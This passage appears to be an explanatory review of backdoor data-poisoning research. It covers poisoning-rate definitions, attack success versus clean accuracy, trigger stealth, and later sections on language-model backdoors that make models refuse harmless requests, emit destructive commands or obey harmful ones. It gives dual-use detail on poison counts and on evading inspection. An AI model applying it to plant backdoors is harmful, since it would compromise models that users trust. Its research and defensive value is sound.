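# Poisoning Rate, Trigger Stealth and Clean Accuracy in Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks

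## What is a backdoor attack, and how are its success and its cost measured?

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a neural network, usually by altering its training data. The network still behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack to deep learning in *BadNets*. They were concerned about people who pay an outside party to train a network or who download a trained one. They built a traffic-sign detector that recognised signs about as well as an honestly trained one, but mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note. They gave the attacker two goals. The network must stay accurate on the user's own clean test images, since otherwise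 the user will reject it, and it must give the wrong answer when the trigger is present. An attacker also wants to avoid detection, but it is much less clear how this affects the other two goals. Poisoning fewer training images or hiding the trigger better might make the backdoor work less often, or might reduce accuracy on clean images more.

### A poisoned image, from training to test

Most of the measurements come from small image collections. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as bird, truck and ship. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 are training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 are test images (1,000 per class).

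A network that sorts these photographs is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly feeds in labelled images, computes a loss (a score for how far the answers are from the labels), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Using any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether or not a person would consider that pattern relevant.

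Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer "bird", which is called the target class. The trigger is a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of the image, which *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) adopts from Gu and colleagues. The attacker takes a photograph of a truck, adds the pattern and labels the image "bird". This is a poisoned example, and because its label is wrong, the attack is called a dirty-label attack. Given enough such images, the model lowers its training loss by learning both that the shape of a truck predicts "truck" and that the pattern, when present, predicts "bird" whatever else is in the image. At test time, the model classifies an unmarked truck as a truck and the same truck with the pattern as a bird. When Turner and colleagues reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images were enough to make it very successful.

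### The formulas and their denominators

Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $m$ the poison count, the number of them that are poisoned. Write $f$ for a network trained on clean data, $\tilde f$ for the backdoored one, $T(x)$ for the test image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for its true label and $t$ for the target class. Then

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{m}{n}$$

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } y \neq t \text{ and } \tilde f(T(x)) = t}{\text{number of test images with } y \neq t}$$

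$$\text{clean accuracy of } \tilde f = \frac{\text{number of test images with } \tilde f(x) = y}{\text{number of test images}}$$

$$\text{clean accuracy drop} = \text{clean accuracy of } f - \text{clean accuracy of } \tilde f$$

Papers use different denominators to calculate the poisoning rate. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues poisoned images from only one class and gave the rate as a share of that class, so 75 images count as 1.5%. In the appendix, where they reproduce the older attack, they divide by the whole training set, so the same 75 images count as 0.15%. Comparing the two percentages directly would give an error of a factor of ten.

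The choice matters most for attacks that can poison only images from the target class. Such an attack can poison at most 10% of the training set in CIFAR-10 and at most 1% in CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of 100 classes. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) runs attacks of this kind on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.7%, which amounts to 350 of the 500 images in the target class.

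Papers also differ on whether poisoned images replace clean ones or are added to them. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to an intact training set. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) divides the number of poisoned examples by the total of poisoned and clean examples. If an attacker adds 5,000 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones, the rate is 10% of the original set and 9.1% of the enlarged one. At 0.15%, the difference is negligible. At high rates, replacement also removes clean examples from training, and that loss, rather than the backdoor, may cause part of any drop in accuracy.

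The number of poisoned examples also depends on the size of the dataset. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of images and text from the web. That is about 40,000 examples, whereas the same rate in CIFAR-10's training set is five.

The ASR formula leaves out images that already belong to the target class, because they would inflate the result even without a backdoor. A clean network with 94% accuracy will label about 940 of the 1,000 bird photographs as birds, with or without a pattern in the corner, and counting them would give it an ASR of more than 9%. Some papers narrow the denominator further. *Narcissus* (2022) compares attacks that work on every other class with attacks that work on a single source class, and scores the single-source attacks on that class alone.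 *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only images that the backdoored network classified correctly before the trigger was added. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also runs the clean network on the same triggered images, which is a sensible safeguard against counting ordinary mistakes as successes.

### Four things called stealth

Researchers call an attack stealthy for several unrelated reasons, often without separating them. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) treats a lower poisoning rate and a smaller change to the image as two ways of making an attack stealthier. These need to be kept separate when measuring an attack's cost, and "stealthy" has two other meanings.

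When few examples are poisoned, a random check can easily miss them all. If 75 of 50,000 images are poisoned, someone who checks 500 at random has nearly an even chance of seeing none of them, however obvious the trigger is.

**A faint trigger.** The attacker can shift the brightness of the corner pixels slightly instead of painting over them. Turner and colleagues tried shifts as small as 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The size of the change is the trigger strength. It can differ between training and use, so a claim that a trigger is faint should specify which images it describes. In the *Narcissus* attack on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that the largest pixel change was about three times as great in the test images as in the poisoned training images.

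A truck labeled "bird" is easy to notice even if the trigger is invisible. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this mismatch by altering only photographs of birds and leaving the label "bird" in place. Han and colleagues report that, in an exercise run by Zeng and colleagues, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered content but correct labels.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a variant in which the attacker leaves every training photograph unchanged and falsifies some of the labels. Comparing the pixels with the originals will not reveal the attack, because only the labels have changed.

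A trigger may also be sample-specific, meaning the pixel changes differ from image to image, so there is no single pattern to look for.

A backdoor can leave measurable differences in the inputs, in the features (the intermediate values that the network computes from an image) or in the parameters. Tajalli and colleagues call such a difference a footprint. They compared ten attacks and found none with a consistently small footprint in all three places. Two attacks that barely change the image still left traces inside the network.

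### Three things called cost

"Paying more" is just as ambiguous, partly because different parties do the paying.

A backdoor attack can lower clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Nearly every paper reports this drop, and it is the side effect an attacker has most reason to avoid, because users can measure clean accuracy even if they don't suspect an attack.

The network may also pay in units or weights that it gives over to the backdoor. Gu and colleagues looked inside their digit classifier and found filters in the first layer that appeared to do nothing except detect the trigger. In the traffic-sign network they found no such filters, but they did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only when the trigger was present. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a test platform for backdoors, offer a number for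 this kind of separation. Take the $k$ most active neurons in the next-to-last layer on clean inputs, $N_c$, and the $k$ most active on triggered inputs, $N_t$. The neuron-separation ratio is

$$1 - \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t \cup N_c|}$$

It is 0 if the two sets are the same and 1 if they share no neurons. With $k = 100$ and 80 shared neurons, it is $1 - 80/120$, or about 0.33.

A backdoor can use a separate set of neurons without reducing accuracy on clean images. The digit classifier with dedicated backdoor filters misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. Those filters may have been doing little before they were used for the backdoor. The number of units a backdoor uses and the network's accuracy must therefore be measured separately.

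Finally, the attacker may need more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR if a fainter trigger or a correct label makes the backdoor harder to learn. In one of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attacks, 75 poisoned images no longer worked when the trigger was made less visible, but 300 or more still did. The extra images do not necessarily make the network less accurate.

### How small a drop in accuracy can anyone see?

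Reported drops in clean accuracy are often very small. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues report 94.7% for the clean network, 94.5% for one with the BadNets attack at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 94.7% for the same attack at 0.3%. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is evidence that the lower poisoning rate does less damage only if the measurements are precise enough to detect a difference that small.

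A test set is a sample of all the photographs that the network might meet. For a network with 94% accuracy and 10,000 test images, the standard error from sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0024$$

or 0.24 percentage points, which is 24 images. If the clean and the backdoored network each had their own test set, the errors would combine to $\sqrt{2} \times 0.24 \approx 0.34$ points. By the usual 95% criterion, a drop would then have to reach almost 0.7 points before it stood out from chance.

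Testing both networks on the same images helps because an unlucky draw of hard photographs lowers both scores, and the effect largely cancels when one subtracts them. The remaining variation comes from training, since each run starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same kind of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the fixed test set. If backdoored networks vary about as much, the gap between one clean and one backdoored network on shared images has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.15 \approx 0.21$ points, and the threshold falls to roughly 0.4 points.

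The 0.24 points of sampling error already include most of the variation between runs. A run that scores unusually well on the 10,000 test images mostly does so by chance and is hardly a better network. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of new photographs the runs would differ by about 0.03 points, and only that variation is additional to the sampling error.

This holds for networks that have finished training under stable conditions. When Jordan cut training from 64 passes through the data to four, the standard deviation rose to 0.56 points, nearly all of it from real differences in quality between the networks. Picard trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500 different seeds in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) and found accuracies near 90.5% about as common as those near 91.0%, so the seed alone can change accuracy by half a point.

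Jordan's figures imply that two equally good networks will disagree on about 440 of the 10,000 test photographs, with one right and the other wrong. If each disagreement is like a coin toss, chance alone will typically put one network about 20 photographs ahead. The 0.2-point drop for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate is exactly 20 photographs. If each figure comes from a single training run, that drop is not evidence that the attack reduces accuracy, and the apparent recovery at 0.3% is not evidence that poisoning fewer images helps. WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, scored 93.4% at a 5% poisoning rate in the same comparison. That is a drop of 1.3 points, or 130 photographs, which is far too large for this kind of chance variation to explain.

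Repeating the training reduces the error further. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) used five runs of each network to compare triggers. With that many runs, noise of the size that Jordan measured would leave a standard error of about 0.09 points on the difference between the averages, so a drop of 0.2 points would be just detectable. Detecting a drop of 0.1 points would take about 18 runs of each network.

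## What happens to attack success and clean accuracy as more of the data are poisoned?

In early backdoor experiments, researchers poisoned a large part of the training data. Gu and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, according to a 2023 comparison of triggers by Abad and colleagues. On handwritten digits, at higher rates the network gave the attacker's answer to more triggered images but also misread more clean ones. Gu and colleagues thought it notable that the attack still worked at 10%.

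The backdoors did little damage to accuracy on clean digits. A separate network was trained for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The worst network misread 0.17 percentage points more clean digits than a network without a backdoor, and some misread 0.05 points fewer. On 10,000 test digits, 0.17 points is 17 digits, and the worst of 90 networks could easily fall that far behind by chance.

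Their traffic-sign results look worse when broken down by class. The clean network averaged 90.0% over three kinds of sign, while the backdoored networks averaged 89.3% with a yellow square as the trigger, 90.2% with a flower and 87.1% with a bomb. On speed-limit signs, the target class that received the wrongly labelled images, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, 84.7% and 76.3% respectively, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly each time. The figures are rough because each comes from a single network and the dataset is small, but all three backdoored networks lost accuracy in the target class. In a dataset with 200 classes of equal size, a ten-point loss in one class would lower the average by only 0.05 points.

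### A steep rise, then a plateau

Later experiments tested much lower poisoning rates, and most show the same pattern. With very few poisoned examples, the trigger has almost no effect. As the rate increases, ASR rises steeply over a narrow range and then levels off, often near 100%. Clean accuracy stays flat or falls slightly.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measures how ASR rises as the number of poisoned examples increases in small steps. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. ASR first rose detectably above the noise at 15 poisoned examples, reached about 50% at 19 and passed 90% at 23, a poisoning rate of 4.2%. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout. In object detection, where a network has to locate things in a picture as well as name them, *CIS-BA* (2025) reports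 that ASR levelled off above a poisoning rate of 0.9% while clean detection remained stable, though on a single test video.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) on four image datasets and four network designs. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of most attacks rose with each increase in the poisoning rate when no one tried to remove the backdoor.

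An attacker who poisons more data than necessary can end up with a backdoor that is easier to remove. In fine-tuning, a common defence, the defender trains the finished network a little further on clean images. When Wu and colleagues did this with clean images amounting to 5% of the training set, the ASR that remained first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Another of their defences deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. Against one attack, it deleted 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. This suggests that the backdoor involves more neurons at the higher rate, although the number deleted may differ from the number the backdoor needs.

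Once ASR has levelled off, poisoning more data can reduce clean accuracy with little benefit to the attacker. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing. They trained three simple classifiers that are not deep networks: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest. At 5%, ASR was already between 96.7% and 100%. The largest loss of clean accuracy was for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST, where raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% increased the loss from 0.5 to 3.3 points but increased ASR only from 99.3% to 99.4%.

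Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed and 2,000 test images. The largest loss of accuracy, 3.3 points, amounts to 66 more misclassified images and is probably a real effect. The next largest, 1.15 points for the SVM on MNIST, amounts to 23 images and could be due to chance.

A simple model shows why the climb is so steep. Let $g(x)$ be the margin by which a clean image's true class outscores the target class. Suppose that the trigger raises the target's score, relative to the true class, by the same amount $c$ on every image. Ignoring the other classes, the answer flips when $c$ exceeds the margin, so

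$$\text{ASR} = P\big(g(x) < c\big)$$

Poisoning more examples increases $c$. If most images have similar margins, $c$ exceeds nearly all of them within a short range, and ASR rises sharply. Further increases then change few predictions. Because $c$ is not part of the score of an image without the trigger, increasing it does not directly affect clean accuracy. In a deep network, $c$ varies from image to image, so ASR rises less abruptly.

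### Clean accuracy in 11,120 backdoored networks

Testing whether clean accuracy stays flat means detecting differences of a fraction of a percentage point, which takes many networks. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored networks and 60 clean ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes. They used the standard AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet designs and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. Most of the triggers were coloured squares in three sizes, five positions and three colours. Poisoned images replaced their clean originals.

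Abad and colleagues started with networks pretrained on another collection of photographs. In GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, they retrained only the final layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. AlexNet hardly learned the backdoor this way, so they also retrained its last few layers.

The table gives their average clean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations. The last two columns, in percentage points, follow from those figures.

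| Dataset | Network | Clean | 0.5% poisoned | 2% poisoned | Drop at 2% | Standard error of drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AlexNet | 98.50 ± 0.19 | 98.41 ± 0.19 | 98.31 ± 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| MNIST | GoogLeNet | 98.75 ± 0.12 | 98.67 ± 0.14 | 98.58 ± 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 98.83 ± 0.18 | 98.64 ± 0.32 | 98.19 ± 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | VGG | 99.09 ± 1.17 | 99.22 ± 1.16 | 99.30 ± 0.28 | −0.21 | 0.52 |
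| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 85.17 ± 0.37 | 84.89 ± 0.40 | 84.40 ± 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 92.54 ± 0.15 | 92.38 ± 0.20 | 92.18 ± 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 96.88 ± 0.14 | 96.68 ± 0.20 | 96.56 ± 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.02 ± 0.47 | 92.87 ± 0.53 | 92.77 ± 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| TinyImageNet | AlexNet | 21.73 ± 0.61 | 21.60 ± 0.69 | 20.89 ± 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
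| TinyImageNet | GoogLeNet | 70.07 ± 0.17 | 70.02 ± 0.23 | 69.79 ± 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet | 83.96 ± 0.19 | 82.90 ± 0.57 | 81.90 ± 0.99 | 2.06 | 0.11 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG | 72.66 ± 0.23 | 72.60 ± 0.22 | 72.33 ± 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Each clean average covers five networks. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the design implies about 225 networks behind each backdoored average (45 squares, five runs each), and on MNIST about 150. For ResNet on TinyImageNet, the standard error of the drop is therefore

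$$\sqrt{\frac{0.193^2}{5} + \frac{0.992^2}{225}} \approx 0.11$$

Most of that uncertainty comes from the five clean networks. With so few of them, a drop has to be about 2.7 times its standard error to meet the usual 95% criterion. At a poisoning rate of 2%, nine of the twelve drops meet that criterion, all except those for AlexNet and VGG on MNIST and VGG on CIFAR-10. In those nine rows, average accuracy also falls with each increase in the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 1%, 1.5% and 2%. At 0.5%, only ResNet's drops on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are large enough to meet the criterion.

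Poisoning more of the data lowers clean accuracy on average, but usually very little. Apart from ResNet on TinyImageNet, no network lost as much as 0.9 points at a 2% poisoning rate. Someone checking one suspicious network would rarely notice the drop. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gap between one clean and one backdoored network has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which is more than the average drop of 0.32.

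Abad and colleagues conjecture that clean accuracy falls more with larger datasets and stronger models. The conjecture rests largely on ResNet, which lost two points on TinyImageNet, while GoogLeNet and VGG lost only about 0.3. The frozen layers could not learn new features for the trigger, so the experiment also cannot show whether a backdoor competes with the main task for features when the whole network is trained.

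### TrojanZoo's "leverage" curve

One can also leave the poisoning rate off the graph and plot the attacker's gain directly against the user's loss. Pang and colleagues did this for eight attacks on CIFAR-10, varying the share of triggered inputs in the training data and keeping the clean accuracy drop within 3%. For each attack they rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1. If $a$ is the ASR and $d$ the clean accuracy drop, the standard way to do this is

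$$a' = \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}, \qquad d' = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

All the curves bent strongly, meaning that most of the rise in ASR came with only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Pang and colleagues call this a leverage effect. We would expect it when ASR climbs steeply and then levels off. A little more poison greatly raises ASR during the climb, but once ASR has leveled off, the same addition hardly changes it and may lower accuracy slightly.

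The rescaling removes the size of both effects. For example, an effective attack's ASR might run from 20% to 100% while the drop runs from 0.1 to 0.3 points, and a weak attack's ASR might run from 10% to 12% while the drop runs from 0.5 to 3 points. The same point on the rescaled graph, $a' = 0.9$ and $d' = 0.2$, then represents an ASR of 92% and a drop of 0.14 points for the effective attack, but an ASR of 11.8% and a drop of 1 point for the weak one.

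Rescaling stretches every attack's curve to the same height, so it magnifies noise as readily as a real effect. This matters in practice because Pang and colleagues, using the same trigger size and transparency as in the graph, measured an ASR of 100% for two of the attacks but only 10.3% and 11.5% for two others, roughly what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The 3% limit also excludes any setting that does serious damage. The bend in the curves is credible, but the curves don't show how many points of clean accuracy are lost for a given gain in ASR.

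### Why clean accuracy falls

Dirty-label attacks may lower clean accuracy because the network has fewer clean examples, because the wrong labels act as noise, or because the backdoor relies on features that the main task also uses.

When poisoned images replace clean ones, the network has fewer clean examples to learn from, but at low poisoning rates this explains little of the drop in clean accuracy. Even if the error rate were inversely proportional to the number of clean images, a steeper relation than deep networks usually show, losing 2% of the images would raise ResNet's error on TinyImageNet only from 16.0% to 16.4%, about a sixth of the observed drop in accuracy. Gu and colleagues also saw clean errors increase with the poisoning rate, even though they added poisoned copies and removed no clean images.

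At very high poisoning rates, the shortage of clean training examples matters more. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a defence at rates of up to 50%. Clean accuracy fell above a rate of 30% for WaNet, the image-warping attack, and above 40% for another attack. WaNet also distorts some images whose labels it leaves correct, so at a rate of 50% only 30% of the training images were untouched. The defence was active in these tests, so it may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

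An attack that poisons only one class uses up that class's clean examples at a much lower poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues tested the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and checked the backdoored network on a sample of clean training images. It classified 99% of them correctly at a poisoning rate of 5% and 92% at 10%. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the data, so at the higher rate every training image in the target class carried the trigger. Wu and colleagues conclude only that the network fitted clean data less well, but the loss may be concentrated in the target class, since a network that misclassified most trigger-free images of that class and few others would score about 92%.

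A wrong label misleads the network unless something in the image predicts that label. The trigger does this once the network has learned to recognise it.

Khan and Abusaqer's results support this. In a separate experiment they gave random wrong labels to the same shares of the training images, without adding a trigger. These are the losses in clean accuracy at a rate of 20%, in percentage points:

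| Dataset | Classifier | Random wrong labels | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 7.05 | 0.25 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 4.95 | 1.15 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 6.00 | 3.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In both experiments, 1,600 of the 8,000 images had wrong labels, so the classifiers had the same number of clean examples. On MNIST, logistic regression lost seven points of clean accuracy when the wrong labels were random and a quarter of a point when the mislabeled images carried a white square. The comparison is imperfect because the random labels were spread over all the wrong classes, while the backdoor labels all named one class. Even so, the gap for the linear classifiers is too large to attribute to the use of a single seed.

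If this explanation is right, a backdoor that fails may do more damage per poisoned image than one that works, because the network hasn't learned the trigger that explains the wrong labels. TinyImageNet is a good test case because its training set of 100,000 images has only 500 per class, so a poisoning rate of 2% adds about 2,000 wrongly labelled images to a class with 500 genuine ones. When Abad and colleagues placed the square in a corner, ASR on TinyImageNet was usually around 0%. Those networks were trained on about 2,000 wrongly labelled images in the target class and apparently did not use the square, which would have explained the labels.

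That could explain why the standard deviation of ResNet's accuracy rose from 0.19 points among clean networks to 0.99 at a poisoning rate of 2%. One test would be to compare the networks with a square in the corner to those with a square in the middle, where the backdoor worked. If unexplained labels do the damage, the corner networks should have lost more accuracy. But this doesn't explain why GoogLeNet and VGG, which had the same kind of poisoned data, lost only about 0.3 points.

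A linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight for each class. To learn a white square in the bottom right corner as a trigger, it raises the weights that connect those pixels to the target class. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in clean MNIST digits, so the higher weights affect only triggered images. Fashion-MNIST garments can fill more of the frame, and the same weights push a clean garment that reaches the corner towards the target class. This may explain why the linear SVM lost more clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, but Fashion-MNIST is also harder in general.

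Deep networks could have the same problem with features in their inner layers, such as a unit that responds both to the trigger and to some real shape. This might explain the losses on speed-limit signs. But if sharing features greatly reduced clean accuracy, we would expect some triggers to reduce it much more than others. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared four trigger patterns in 180 training runs on CIFAR-10 and a collection of flower photographs. They poisoned 10% of the target class, which is 1% of CIFAR-10 and about 2% of the flowers. The choice of pattern significantly affected ASR but had very little effect on clean accuracy.

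### An experiment to separate the causes

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to train the same network on several versions of one dataset, altering the same $m$ images in each. The researcher would also add a blank border to every image, for the reason given in the last row.

| Version | What happens to the $m$ images | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | They stay as they are | The baseline |
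| Deletion | The researcher removes them | Against clean: the cost of fewer examples |
| Relabelling | They get the target label but no trigger | Against deletion: the cost of unexplained wrong labels |
| Backdoor | They get the target label and a trigger inside the picture | Against relabelling: how much of that cost the trigger prevents |
| Border backdoor | They get the target label and a trigger in the border | Against backdoor: the cost of sharing pixels with the main task |

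The border is unused in clean images, so a trigger placed there shares no pixels with the main task, although deeper layers might still combine information from both.

Relabelling also enlarges the target class, and a network trained on more examples of one label may predict it more often. Truong and colleagues avoided this by replacing clean images in the target class with poisoned ones and leaving the unaltered originals in their own classes, so every class kept its size. With that design, the deletion version would have to remove the replaced target-class images instead.

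Khan and Abusaqer ran the clean, relabelling and backdoor versions, but used random wrong labels instead of the target label. The missing versions are not hard to produce, but the differences between them may be tiny. Based on the earlier estimate from Jordan's measurements, detecting a 0.1-point drop on CIFAR-10 takes about 18 runs of each version. Researchers should also report accuracy for each class, because a loss confined to the target class could be too small to notice in the average.

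### The same poison count can give 3% or 80%

The same poisoning rate can produce different ASRs depending on which examples the attacker poisons, so a curve that shows one ASR for each rate can mislead. Researchers usually pick these examples at random, and Wu and colleagues note that ASR often fluctuates widely when someone repeats an attack with a new random choice. In their image experiments, the choice mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference in most cases at 10%.

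In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) measured how much ASR can vary in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They studied three backdoors, which made the model refuse harmless requests, answer with a destructive computer command or agree to harmful requests. For each backdoor, they changed only the set of poisoned examples and kept the model, clean data, trigger and poison count fixed. Across the three backdoors, ASR ranged from 3% to 80%. Each training step used all the data at once, so the order of the examples could not have caused the differences.

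Random sets of poisoned examples had an average ASR of 4% for the refusal backdoor, 39% for the command and 28% for harmful compliance. Out of 1,500 random sets for each backdoor, those that did best on a validation measure reached 39%, 76% and 52%. A researcher who tried a handful of random sets for the refusal backdoor would probably have concluded that it did not work at that poison count. Poisoned examples can duplicate or reinforce one another's effects, so the strength of a set is not the sum of its members' strengths.

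Muhamed and colleagues ran these experiments with the smallest poison count they had tested at which the attack had a noticeable effect. Results should vary most at this point, where attack success is just starting to rise, because a small change in how strongly the network responds to the trigger can flip many answers. On the plateau, almost every answer has already flipped.

In all of these settings, even those with higher attack success, the model produced the attacker's response to fewer than 5% of inputs without a trigger. ASR can therefore differ by tens of points at the same poisoning rate without the backdoor activating much more often on clean inputs. This is only one of the ways a model can fail on clean inputs.

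Randomness in ordinary training also makes attack success vary. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data, their chosen poison sets had an ASR of 0% as long as each training step used all the data. With the usual small batches in random order, the same data gave an ASR of up to 71% for some seeds. In the LoRA experiment, ASR also varied widely between runs midway through its rise. An average ASR of 50% may therefore mean that the trigger almost always works in half the networks and almost never works in the rest.

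## Is it the share or the number of poisoned examples that matters?

Most of the experiments so far used a training set of fixed size, so increasing the number of poisoned examples also raised the poisoning rate. The results therefore cannot show which of the two a backdoor depends on. Separating them requires changing the amount of clean data.

Under the share hypothesis, ASR depends on $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the training set. An attacker who faces ten times as much data then needs ten times as many poisoned examples to reach the same ASR. Under the count hypothesis, ASR depends only on $m$, so adding clean data doesn't change it.

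Early image experiments were inconclusive. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared several poisoning attacks at a fixed rate of 1% on training sets of different sizes, so the number of poisoned examples grew with the training set. Attack success showed no consistent trend. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) instead fixed the number of poisoned examples, in networks that learn to match images with text. With 300 poisoned examples, ASR stayed the same from 50,000 training examples to 3 million. With 75, it stayed high until the training set reached about a million examples, then fell.

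That result fits both the count hypothesis and a threshold in the share. The attack worked with 300 poisoned examples in 3 million (0.01%) and with 75 in one million (0.0075%), but it weakened with 75 in two million (about 0.004%). A minimum share of about 0.005% would explain every result. Once an attack's success rate has levelled off, the poisoned examples can be diluted a lot before the rate drops noticeably, so a useful test has to include counts that fail.

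### Language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran such a test for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

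The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, where perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

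The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. No single minimum share can explain the results, because 100 documents did not work in the smallest model at 0.0014% of its data, while 250 documents worked in the largest model at a share almost nine times smaller.

However, model size and clean data grew together in this comparison. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so the increase in size might have hidden a real dilution effect from the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data test this by varying the clean text while holding the model fixed, and the attack was about equally effective in all of them. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of clean data, whereas the main comparison covers more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues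 accept that a larger model may be easier to poison and that clean data may weaken the attack slightly.

Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from many stages of its training. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. Over 300 training steps, they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already trained on. Packing many of them into a single step raised the number needed. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which packing examples into one step does not provide. The stage of training made little difference. Four fully poisoned batches gave a high ASR both at step 35,000 and at step 142,000, after the model had trained on four times as much clean text.

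Training on clean data after the poisoned data weakens a backdoor. Pythia's ASR declined slowly during further training on clean text. In a fine-tuning experiment with all the poison at the start, later clean examples brought ASR close to zero. The finding that a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples applies to poison spread through the training set.

### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

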